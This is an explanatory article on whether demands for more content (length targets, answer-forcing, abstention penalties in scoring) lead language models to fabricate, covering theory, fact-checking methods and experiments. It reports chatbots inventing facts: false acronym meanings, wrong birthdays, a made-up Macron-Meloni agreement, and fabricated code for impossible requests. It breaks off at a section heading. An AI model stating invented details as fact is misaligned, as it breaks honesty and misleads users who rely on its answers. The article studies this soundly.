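# Does demand for more content push language models to fabricate?

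## What fabrication is and how a request can demand it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Some of what they write is false, such as a wrong date of birth, a court case that never took place or a book that doesn't exist. Researchers usually call such output hallucination. It has several known causes, and another suspected cause is that the people who use and build the models often ask for more content than a model has facts to supply. For example, a user wants a thousand words on an obscure village, a form requires an entry in every box, or a test gives no marks for a blank answer. These demands might add falsehoods, or they might only bring out falsehoods that would have appeared anyway. To tell which, we first need to know how a model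 comes to state anything false.

### How fluent text comes to be false

Developers train a model in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, an algorithm runs through an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the words which actually come next receive a higher probability. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The probability of a whole passage is then the product of the probabilities of its successive words:

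P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The program writes by picking a word according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the step, and nothing in this procedure checks whether a statement is true.

Spelling and matching parentheses follow consistent patterns, so models stop making errors in them as they grow. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) contrasts these patterns with pets' birthdays. Given millions of labelled photographs, an algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no algorithm can learn to work out a pet's birthday from its photograph, because the photograph contains no information about the date. Pretraining is harder still, because the text has no labels marking statements as true or false. Suppose a model has to continue a sentence that begins with a person's name and "was born on", and that person's birthday never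 appeared in its training text. The model has learned to put a date there in the usual format, but it has no basis for choosing the right one, so it produces a well-formed sentence with an arbitrary date.

Smooth prose is therefore no sign of truth, and some evidence links it slightly to falsehood. *Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) used a classifier to score how strongly dialogue responses read as stories, from 0 to 1. In three collections, hallucinated responses scored higher on average than truthful ones: 0.62 against 0.52, 0.66 against 0.56, and 0.66 against 0.64. This is weak evidence about models, because people wrote the responses in the first collection, and the gap is smallest in the third, which pairs hallucinated responses from ChatGPT with correct reference answers.

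### Fabrication, hallucination and confabulation

A fabrication is a specific, plausible statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported. This definition excludes gibberish, fiction that a user asked for, and guesses that the model marks as guesses. It also excludes vague answers such as "sometime in autumn", which commits the model to less than "30 September" does. Instead of fabricating, a model can abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by outputting "I don't know". In a long answer, it can do something similar by leaving out a doubtful detail.

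"Hallucination" is the more common word, but Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) point out in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that in psychiatry it means a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for producing incorrect details without recognising them as incorrect, though they concede that fewer people understand it. Sui and colleagues add that "confabulation" is more considerate towards people with mental illness and also fits healthy people, who routinely fill gaps when they reconstruct a memory. Clinicians use the term "provoked confabulation" when a person who does not know the answer to a question gives one anyway. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes a protocol that uses this to collect false answers from people. Researchers have studied much the same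 situation in experiments on witnesses under pressure to answer.

Authors who write about language models disagree on what "confabulation" covers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves it for claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts off the program's random choices. In its example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines a confabulation as an output that stays incorrect whatever one changes at the time of answering. The sotorasib case fits only the first definition, while a wrong date that a model repeats every time fits only the second. "Fabrication" covers both. In ordinary speech it suggests an intention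 to deceive, which is why some authors favour "confabulation", but applied to a model it describes the statement and implies nothing about a motive.

### Demands in the prompt and demands in the scoring

A length target is an instruction to produce a given number of words, pages or items. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, quotes a typical one from a widely used test of instruction-following: "Write a 300+ word summary". A model can omit any particular detail and still meet such a target, as long as it includes enough other content.

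Answer-forcing is an instruction or format that does not let the model decline an individual question, such as "make your best guess if unsure" or a form with a required date-of-birth field.

An abstention penalty is a scoring rule that gives "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. For example, a test might give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including a blank. Kalai and colleagues argue that under such a rule, guessing is always a better strategy than abstaining.

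Length targets and answer-forcing are instructions in the prompt, so they affect one request, and a user can delete the instruction and compare the two answers. An abstention penalty normally affects the model indirectly. The model has no information about the scoring when it answers, but developers use scores to choose training data, algorithms and finished models. The penalty shapes the model directly in reinforcement finetuning, a later training stage in which the developer scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Its effect then carries over into every later request, including those that don't demand a certain length or an answer.

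The division is imperfect. An examiner can print the scoring rule in the question itself, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric, and the penalty then applies to that one request. The 300-word instruction comes from a benchmark, so a developer who works to raise the score on that benchmark is also training the model to meet length targets. An experiment that removes a demand from the prompt does not change what the model learned in training.

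### Falsehood without an added demand

Models fabricate even when the prompt does not demand it. On 11 November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. None searched the web, asked for context or abstained, although the question set no length and did not forbid "I don't know".

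Giving the model an explicit option not to answer does not always help either. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the same work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond in day-month format "if you know". In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. One could object that requiring a date format encourages the model to give a date despite the condition.

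These are anecdotes, and the models in them are no longer new. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall on which refusing to answer is not penalized, gives a broader and more recent measure. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it does not have the answer. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, reports rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Argon got about 48% of the questions right, so its 4% amounts to roughly two wrong answers per hundred questions. The rate varies widely among these leading models, so it evidently depends a good deal on how developers build them.

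All of these models, however, had been trained further after pretraining, and a penalty for abstaining during that training may have affected their behavior. They therefore provide a baseline that is free only of demands in the prompt. A baseline that is also free of scoring requires a model that has only been pretrained.

### Facts that appear only once

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in 2024 that such a pretrained model's rate of false answers is, roughly, at least the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once. Kalai and colleagues extended the result to cover prompts and abstentions. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

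The reasoning starts from Alan Turing's insight that the share of one-off items in a sample estimates how much the sample has missed. Suppose a naturalist catches birds at random, and one catch in five is the only one of its species so far. The naturalist should then expect about one in five of the next catches to be a new species. The same estimate applies to birthdays in training text. Einstein's appears in many documents, while some people's appear only in a single obituary. If one-off birthdays make up 20% of the sample, then about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthdays the training text never gave. The model has no reason to prefer one date over another for those people, so a guess is right about once in 365 times.

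The argument uses calibration to explain why the model answers even when it cannot know the right date. A model is calibrated, in the weak sense the proof requires, if the responses to which it gives high probability appear in real text about as often as its probabilities imply. A model that gives every birthday from its training text correctly and outputs "I don't know" for everyone else makes no errors, but it predicts text poorly, because real documents about those other people do state a date. In the birthday example, its miscalibration would be about 20 percentage points. Pretraining tends to reduce this mismatch, because as long as it exists, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions. A model that fits the text well therefore produces dates for people whose birthdays were not in its training text about as often as real text does, and nearly all of those dates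 are wrong.

Written out, the result is that with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of one-off facts, E the smallest number of wrong answers available to any question (364 for birthdays), N the number of training examples and δ the miscalibration. The second term costs about half a percentage point. The third depends heavily on the amount of data: nearly twelve points with a million examples, about half a point with a billion. With a billion examples and perfect calibration, 20% one-off birthdays guarantee an error rate of about 19%. For the abstaining model described above, δ cancels s and the guarantee disappears, as it should.

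The result applies only to arbitrary facts, where no pattern connects one answer to the next. It sets no minimum error rate for country capitals, which appear over and over in training text and which models rarely get wrong. The proof also assumes that the training text is free of errors and that the test questions come from the same source, though Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail. The most important limit is that the result concerns a model before later training, so the 20% is not a forecast for a finished chatbot. Later training aims to remove false answers, and a model that abstains where it should is, in this technical sense, badly calibrated.

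Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent falsehoods, though. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, work in a simpler setting without prompts, in which every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true. They prove that a model that gives any probability to statements outside its training data will very probably produce falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more data alone does not fix this. The abstaining model avoids the problem because it says nothing beyond its training data.

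Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models small enough to control, which predict each item only from the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film records listing actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false output records rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. The theory permits a slope of one half rather than one because miscalibration also rose.

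Their second experiment bears more closely on demand. They trained a small neural language model on invented biographies, about 28% of which appeared only once, and late in training repeated 5% of the examples ten times. False statements fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions barely changed, so the model's gaps in knowledge stayed much the same. Without adding new facts, the repetition made the model overconfident about a few biographies and so less likely to draw on those it had barely learned. With two GPT-2 models, however, only early repetition helped, and late repetition made matters worse. Invented biographies are also a narrow test.

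A model that lacks a person's birthday can give a wrong date, answer "I don't know", or leave the birthday out. A demand for content may well affect which of these the reader gets, though it doesn't create the gap. How often does a request for 300 words, an instruction to guess, or a score of zero for blank answers lead a model to state something false when it would otherwise have answered "I don't know" or left the fact out?

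## How to check a long answer and test whether the demand caused its errors

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements. To test whether the demand for more content caused the false ones, a researcher has to count them and compare that number with how many the same model would have produced without the demand.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Most checkers treat an answer as a list of atomic claims, which are short statements that each carry one checkable piece of information. Suppose a model's biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty contains the sentence "He appeared in *The Devil's Advocate*, a 1997 film by Taylor Hackford." A person, or a program that calls another language model, can check it in four steps:

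1. Split the sentence into atomic claims. Here there are three: he appeared in the film, it came out in 1997, and Hackford directed it.
2. Make each claim self-contained. "Hackford directed it" becomes "Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*", because otherwise nobody can tell which film to look up.
3. Look for evidence in an encyclopedia, on the web or in documents that the user supplied.
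4. Mark the claim as supported or not supported.

Splitting can introduce errors. "According to his rivals, he forged his diploma" may become "He forged his diploma", which is a different claim. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) use a language model to restore what splitting removes. It replaces pronouns and incomplete names, restores lost references to time, cause and comparison, adds unstated context, and revises any claim that is still too vague to verify. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) split only complicated sentences, check simple ones whole, and run a second search on any part that remains in doubt. In one test that didn't sort sentences by complexity, the second search raised the share of unsupported sentences caught from 16% to 52%, but it also led the system to reject more supported ones. Retrieving twice as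 many results in the first search did not help.

Marking the claims also requires rules. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) instructs its checking model to count a claim as supported only if the evidence establishes all of it, and as refuted if any part is refuted. A page about a namesake counts as irrelevant, and a figure for one year does not by itself refute a claim about another.

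"Not supported" is a wider category than "false". Niwa and colleagues collected 1,913 claims from models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Annotators found support for 929 and evidence against 250. They could not tell from the evidence whether another 559 were true, and the rest were opinions or other statements that nobody could check. Marking each claim as either supported or not supported would group the 559 with the 250. That fits the definition of fabrication as a false or unsupported statement, but it makes the count depend on which sources the checker searches. The count can also depend on the date, since the answers to 46% of the questions could change over time.

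The same procedure gives a user a list of claims to cut, but deleting all of them would remove some true statements. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared the automatic checker VeriScore with two human annotators on 300 claims. Where the annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. It is therefore better to look up the rejected claims by hand and cut only those that still have no source.

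### How accurate the checkers are

Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, the first widely used checker of this kind, in 2023. It compares each claim with a single Wikipedia page, so it would reject the claim about Hackford if Flaherty's page did not mention the director. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) makes each claim self-contained and runs five Google searches on it. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches in BAFE, which tries a Wikipedia page first. If that fails, it rewrites the claim and runs one Google search. The team tested all three checkers on 786 claims from generated biographies, using the majority verdict of three annotators as the standard.

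| Checker | Agreement with annotators | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 69.97% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84.48% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | 89.31% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

BAFE thus disagreed with the annotators on about 84 of the 786 claims, and FActScore on about 236. BAFE's developers produced the ranking, and it covers only biographies. The annotators could also search the whole internet, which put FActScore at a built-in disadvantage. Still, SAFE's extra searches evidently did not make it more accurate. Zhao and colleagues observed that many of them returned duplicates, and that search snippets often lacked the context needed to judge a claim.

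Newer checkers do better on harder material. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that groups related claims, searches only when its confidence is low and reuses what it finds. On a human-annotated test of long answers, it had a macro-F1 score of 74.05, against 64.58 for FActScore and 62.10 for SAFE. It used about 3 searches per answer, compared with 107 for SAFE. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.21 on the same test without any search. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to performance on supported and unsupported claims, so a checker cannot score well by accepting everything. These scores are not comparable with the agreement rates in the table. EAVer still accepted 36% of the unsupported claims, Opus 42% and SAFE 66%.

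*GauntletScore* (2026) breaks each claim into parts and has more than one independent reader check each part. It matches the best published checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that supplies the document to check against and so does not test the search for evidence. For research reports, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, built a checker that was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE on their benchmark, though checkers of this type also helped to revise the benchmark's labels. They also tested PhD-level specialists by hiding claims with known answers among those the specialists were checking in their own fields. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after four rounds of ruling on disagreements raised by checking programs. Human verdicts are probably a reliable standard for an actor's filmography, but less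 reliable for a claim about control theory.

An imperfect checker can still be used to compare answers written with and without the demand, provided its error rates are the same for both. Suppose it accepts 95% of true claims and 36% of false ones, and the demand lowers the share of true claims from 95% to 90%. The share of claims the checker accepts will fall from about 92% to 89%. The measured drop is smaller than the real one, but constant error rates do not create a drop where there is none.

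### Why one number is not enough

Factual precision is the share of an answer's atomic claims that evidence supports:

precision = S / T

where S is the number of supported claims and T the total. Imagine a short answer with 10 claims, one of them false, and a long answer to the same question with 40 claims, four of them false. Precision is 90% in both cases, yet the number of errors has quadrupled. The reader has also gained 27 true claims, since S has gone from 9 to 36. Whether the longer answer is better depends on what a false claim costs. For someone collecting ideas to look up later, 27 more facts may well justify three more errors. In a court filing, three more errors could be disastrous.

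False claims, precision, and true claims gained are therefore all necessary measures. Together they also show how reliable the added material is. If the long answer had 10 errors instead of four, its precision would be 75%, but nine of the 30 added claims would be false, so only 70% of the added material would be true.

A model can score well on precision by saying very little. Amatya and colleagues trained the same Llama model with five published methods for making answers more factual. One method shortened biographies to about a sentence, which averaged 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12.0 for the original model. Yet it had the highest precision of the five, at 37%, compared with 35% for the original model.

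To correct for this, researchers often use F1@K, the harmonic mean of precision and recall at K. Recall at K is S divided by a target number of facts K, capped at 1. With K set at 20, the short answer in the example has a recall of 0.45 and an F1@20 of 0.60, while the long answer has a recall of 1 and an F1@20 of 0.95. The long answer's score is more than 50% higher even though it has four times as many errors. The score also depends on K. Amatya and colleagues found that changing K moved the score by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

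True claims need to be checked for relevance, because a model can fill space with accurate statements that do not answer the request. Amatya and colleagues found such filler in about two fifths of the long answers. Discounting it lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general requests. These are upper limits, since the filter often threw out relevant claims too. A test of length targets has to allow for filler, because a model can reach 500 words by padding without stating anything false. Errors in the main answer matter more than errors in side details, so they should be counted separately. Only a quarter of the claims that Niwa and colleagues collected answered the question directly, and all six models they tested checked those claims less accurately than the side details.

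### Changing only the demand

To find out whether a demand causes errors, a researcher can ask the same model each question with and without the demand, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. To test length, the two versions might ask for "around 100 words" and "around 500 words", as in Zhao and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o. To test the effect of forcing an answer, one version would permit "I don't know" and the other would insist on a best guess. To test the effect of penalizing abstention during training, a researcher needs two copies of a model, trained identically except for the credit given for abstaining.

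Using the same questions in both conditions is important because results vary so much between questions. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 models 270 impossible programming requests, such as using a software package that does not exist. Differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, while differences between models explained only 15%. Wording may matter as well. Models fabricated on 64% of the requests phrased as internal documentation but on only 43% of those phrased as a learner's question. Each request appeared in only one phrasing, so part of that gap may come from the requests themselves. A test that added a length target and also changed the tone could not separate the two effects.

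Repeated runs are necessary because a single pair of answers may differ by luck. The checker's output also varies. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice, the checker extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. The margin of error should come from resampling whole questions, not individual claims, because errors within an answer can share a cause. For example, if a model confuses a person with a namesake, most of the biography will be wrong.

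Researchers should decide in advance how to score an answer that contains no claims. For the model with the one-sentence biographies, Amatya and colleagues measured 10% precision on general requests when they scored such answers as zero and 78% when they excluded them. This choice could determine the result of an answer-forcing test, since the version that permits "I don't know" will presumably produce more answers without claims. Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting abstentions separately.

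The test also needs questions that the model can answer, to show whether it gives fewer correct answers when the demand is dropped. Dasu and colleagues wrote 91 solvable requests by making small edits to impossible ones, such as replacing a fictional package with a real one. The models wrongly refused these requests only once in 1,547 attempts, so their refusals of impossible requests did not reflect a general reluctance to answer.

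Even a careful test measures the effect of asking for a certain length, which is not quite the effect of the length itself. A model told to write 500 words may write 350, or may change its style as well as its length. Recording the actual length and the number of claims helps show what changed.

### Correlations between length and error

Many studies instead collect answers of different lengths and check whether the longer ones contain more errors. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested six image-processing models on three types of question about 856 chest X-rays. Answers with a hallucination averaged 1,297 characters, and those without one averaged 402. Length predicted hallucination with an AUC of 0.782, meaning that a randomly chosen answer with a hallucination was longer than a randomly chosen answer without one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The study counts failing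 to mention something visible in the X-ray as a hallucination, so these figures do not measure fabrication alone.

Much of this correlation comes from combining different types of question. Gemini 3 Flash's answers to yes/no questions about a specific finding averaged 187 characters, with a hallucination rate of 21%. When Wang and Li asked it for a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that might explain the image, its answers averaged 1,834 characters, with a rate of 97%. Such a request encourages the model to speculate as well as to write more. Within the yes/no questions, the AUC was 0.449, so longer answers were, if anything, slightly less likely to contain an error. For open-ended descriptions, it was 0.645.

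For the diagnoses, the correlation was 0.789, which looks like better evidence that length causes errors, but it may partly reflect the difference between BiomedCLIP and the models that write prose. BiomedCLIP selects findings from a fixed list and averages 128 characters, and going by the reported rates, it produced about two thirds of the error-free diagnoses. Of two models that do write prose, GPT-5.1 averaged 1,725 characters and Gemini 3 Flash 1,084, yet their overall hallucination rates were nearly the same, at 71.1% and 71.2%.

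In Dasu and colleagues' programming study, the median refusal was 2,953 characters long and the median confident fabrication was 2,239. When a model warned that the request might be impossible but wrote the code anyway, the median was 3,011. A refusal can be long because it explains the problem and offers an alternative. This comparison shows that the correlation between length and fabrication can run in either direction. It does not prove that longer answers are safer, because it mixes models whose refusal rates on the impossible requests ranged from 3% for the worst to 60% for the best.

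Arithmetic can also produce a correlation between length and hallucination. Wang and Li marked an answer as hallucinated if it contained any error. If each claim has a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with 10 claims has a 65% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 40 claims has a 98.5% chance. The longer answer contains more errors on average, but its extra claims are no less reliable than the first ones, so expected precision is the same in both.

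Errors may also make answers longer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that wrong answers to short factual questions tend to be longer, and suggests that models add context that keeps a false answer coherent. Length alone identified wrong answers with average AUCs of 0.67 and 0.69 for two small models. Semantic entropy, a much more elaborate method that compares the meanings of several sampled answers, reached 0.77 and 0.73. However, the study counted refusals as hallucinations, and a sentence declining to answer is longer than a two-word answer, so refusals may account for some of the correlation.

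A correlation can also hide a real effect. Models are more accurate about famous people and may write more about them. Long answers would then look accurate even if a length target made each answer less accurate.

Finally, the scoring can depend on length. Some studies label an answer wrong if its ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a short reference answer, is too low. *The Illusion of Progress* found that answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below the usual threshold, whether or not they were true. In one experiment, merely repeating an answer's sentences raised the measured AUC of hallucination detection from 0.852 to 0.964.

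Language models used as judges can err in the other direction. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such judges favour longer responses, and Niwa and colleagues found a related problem in claim checking. One open model marked 54% of claims as supported when it was given only the claim, the date and the relevant evidence, but 93% when it was also given the question and the full answer, despite an instruction to judge only the claim. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 were much less affected.

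A search-based checker may penalise length instead. Longer answers probably include more obscure details, and a true detail that the search fails to find gets the same mark as a false one. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points. A test that changes only the demand does not remove these biases, because the demand changes the length. Showing the checker one self-contained claim at a time reduces the influence of the surrounding text. People could also recheck a sample of accepted and rejected claims from both conditions to see whether the checker's error rates differ between short and long answers.

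## Choosing a length or a number of items

Zhao and colleagues built the BAFE checker to find out how the requested length of a text, such as a biography, affects its accuracy. They asked the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o for the same texts at five lengths and left the rest of the prompt unchanged.

### From 100 words to 500

The experiment covered 183 people of varying professions and fame, and 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, from 26 fields including music and chemistry. Each prompt was "Tell me a bio of" or "Tell me about", followed by the name and an instruction to write around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. BAFE then checked each claim in the answers.

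Factual precision on the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. On the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

A loss of four points, or of little more than one, sounds small, but precision at 500 words averages the added claims with the more reliable first ones. As an illustration, suppose that every 100 words contain 10 claims, and count every unsupported claim as an error. The 10 is an assumption, not a result of the experiment. The biographies then work out as follows:

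| Length requested | Claims | Errors | Error rate among the claims added since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 10 | 0.55 | 5.5% (all 10 claims) |
| 200 words | 20 | 1.56 | 10.1% |
| 500 words | 50 | 4.75 | 10.6% |

Going from 100 words to 500 adds 40 claims and 4.2 errors, so about 10.5% of the added claims are false, compared with 5.5% of the first 10. These percentages would be the same with 8 or 15 claims per 100 words, as long as that rate stays constant as the answer grows. For the other subjects, the figures are 3.4% and 1.9%. In both cases, an added claim is nearly twice as likely to be false as a claim in the short answer.

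If the model had kept the 94.5% precision it had at 100 words, 50 claims would contain 2.75 errors. Just over half of the 4.2 additional errors therefore come from writing more, and the rest from writing less reliably. The reader also gains about 36 true claims.

### Why longer biographies contain more errors

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations on the biographies. Early errors might lead to later ones. The model might become less accurate as the text it has already written gets longer. Or it might run out of facts it has learned reliably.

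To see whether errors cluster, the team gave each supported claim a 0 and each unsupported claim a 1, in order of appearance. They then calculated how strongly the value at one position predicts the value k positions later:

rₖ = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σ (xₜ − x̄)²

Here xₜ is the value at position t and x̄ is the average for that answer. A coefficient near zero means an error at one position barely helps predict whether there is an error at the other. In GPT-4o's biographies, the coefficient was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims further apart. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, showed the same pattern, though Llama's coefficient for neighbouring claims was somewhat higher, at 0.18. Even this weak link may partly come from how checkers split sentences, since one wrong detail can end up in two neighbouring claims.

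The team also planted errors in the first sentences of biographies. In one, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. They then had GPT-4o continue from both the original and altered versions. The changes lowered the precision of the first sentence from 97.08% to 82.95%, but that of the second only from 92.01% to 91.50%. Across all the text after the first sentence, precision was slightly higher in the altered biographies (91.17%) than in the originals (90.79%). The altered biographies also left out a few details, which may explain the difference.

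This is good evidence that errors of detail do not spread within an answer, but weaker evidence about errors of identity. A wrong birthday affects little else in a biography, whereas a model that starts with the wrong profession, or with a namesake, may build the rest of the answer on that mistake.

To test the effect of the text already written, the team asked for biographies in two parts. The first part covered the person's early life or personal life and varied from 100 to 500 words. The second covered the person's career in around 200 words, and BAFE scored only this part. Its precision barely changed as the first part grew from 100 to about 400 words. It fell from 92.50% to 92.26% when the first part covered early life, and rose from 92.49% to 92.79% when it covered personal life.

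Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, study models that process images as well as text. They agree that length itself is not the cause, but they attribute the hallucinations to the model's growing reliance on context to keep a long answer coherent and complete. A model that has already mentioned plates and glasses on a table might add forks that are not in the picture. Their method uses contexts designed to provoke such hallucinations, learns from them to recognise risky passages, and suppresses doubtful objects while the model is writing. It improved results on all their benchmarks, which they take as confirmation of their explanation. This evidence is indirect, because a method can reduce errors even if its designers are wrong about the cause.

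The two findings are compatible. In the GPT-4o test, the earlier text dealt with a different part of the person's life, so it did little to make any particular detail about the career more likely. A description of an image stays with one scene, and each object the model mentions makes others more likely. The GPT-4o test therefore rules out an effect of the amount of text alone, but not a tendency to add details that fit what the model has already written.

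The remaining possible explanation is a shortage of reliable facts. To test it, the team compared answers of equal length that covered a topic in different depth. In one condition, GPT-4o wrote about 400 words on a person's early life and, in a separate answer, about 400 words on their career. In the other, it wrote two 400-word answers, both with about 200 words on each topic, but with the topics in opposite orders. Both conditions therefore produced about 400 words on each topic. Precision was 86.02% when each topic had its own answer and 88.27% when the topics shared one. For early life and personal life, the figures were 82.49% and 85.35%. Across the three possible pairs of topics, precision was 2.25 to 2.86 points higher when the topics shared an answer.

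Since the answers were the same length, the gap must come from how much GPT-4o had to write about one topic. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model asked for a long text uses up its reliable knowledge and then adds details it is less certain of. This is plausible, and it fits the theory about facts that appear only once in the training text. For most people, that text probably repeats a few facts many times and hardly mentions the rest. Although the two shared answers are more accurate, they probably repeat many of the same facts, so they are likely to give the reader fewer different facts than the two separate answers.

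The team acknowledge that they did not observe the model's knowledge directly, and some of the evidence fits their explanation less well. In one of their examples, GPT-4o wrote in a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru that he served as Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court from February 2010. In the 200-word version, it dated his appointment to 2009, which the team count as an error. GPT-4o had not run out of things to say about the appointment, since it gave a different date in the shorter text.

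In the table above, the claims added between 200 and 500 words are hardly less reliable than those added between 100 and 200. If reliable facts ran out steadily, the added claims should get worse with every additional hundred words. The measurements by sentence also drop early, from 97% in the first sentence to 92% in the second, and the average for the remaining text shows little further decline. Averaging over many people may hide a steadier trend, since GPT-4o could run out of facts about an obscure judge in one paragraph and still have plenty about Harrison Ford after 500 words. Filler may also hide it, because a sentence about a judge's "commitment to justice" adds claims with little risk of error. On the other hand, some of the apparent errors in long answers may be true details that BAFE's search failed to find.

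The largest uncertainty is how far the result applies to current models. The word-count experiment used only GPT-4o, and its designers warn that models worse at following length instructions may behave differently. Findings about language models also tend to date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By their measure, 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34%, including hallucinations in specialised fields, had weakened. The 10.5% figure is therefore not a reliable forecast for a model released in 2026. The mechanism is more likely to persist, because every model has more knowledge of some subjects than others, but newer models may write more before they run out of accurate material, or leave out more low-confidence claims.

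### When a short answer is worse

Asking for less text can also produce falsehoods. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing company Giskard, reports this for questions that contain a false assumption. It drew these questions from satirical websites, including *The Onion* in English, *Le Gorafi* in French and *El Mundo Today* in Spanish. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National, a French political party, won the elections. A model replied that Italy would send Carabinieri, and invented a confidential agreement between Emmanuel Macron and Giorgia Meloni to that effect.

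The team tested 17 models with two kinds of instructions. Neutral instructions told the model, for example, to answer the user's questions, while brevity instructions told it to answer briefly, concisely or in a few words. When a question had a made-up premise, the model passed if it rejected the premise, said it knew of no such event, or made clear that it was joking. With the brevity instructions, 11 of the 17 models did significantly worse, and the largest drop was 20%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were among the 11. Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were among the six that showed no significant difference.

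Giskard's own report on the results, *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), offers an explanation. A good rebuttal has to identify the false assumption, explain what is wrong with it and supply the correct information, and a model told to be brief has no room to do all of this. It can then either give a short, false answer or seem unhelpful by rejecting the question.

The explanation is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it. "There is no such plan" is only five words long and would have passed. "Answer in a few words" may also suggest that the question has a simple answer, such as the name of a country. In that case, the instruction works partly by discouraging the model from declining, and allowing longer answers would not solve the problem on its own. A test that kept the word limit but explicitly allowed the model to reject the question could separate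 the two effects.

The result also has some weaknesses. Three of the 17 models under test also judged the answers, by majority vote. The models received 446 questions with short instructions and 430 with neutral ones, so the two sets of questions apparently weren't identical. The benchmark left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models can examine a premise in their working even if the final answer has to be short, so the effect may well be smaller for them.

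GPT-4o became less accurate when Zhao and colleagues asked for more words and when Giskard asked for fewer, but the two tests posed different problems. The biographies were about real people, and even the shortest answers had 100 words, which is ample space to correct a mistake in a question. In Giskard's test, the models had to notice that there was nothing to report. An answer needs enough room to correct the question, so the shortest possible length is not the safest. Beyond that, the quality of additional words depends on the facts available to fill them.

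### Asking for a fixed number of references

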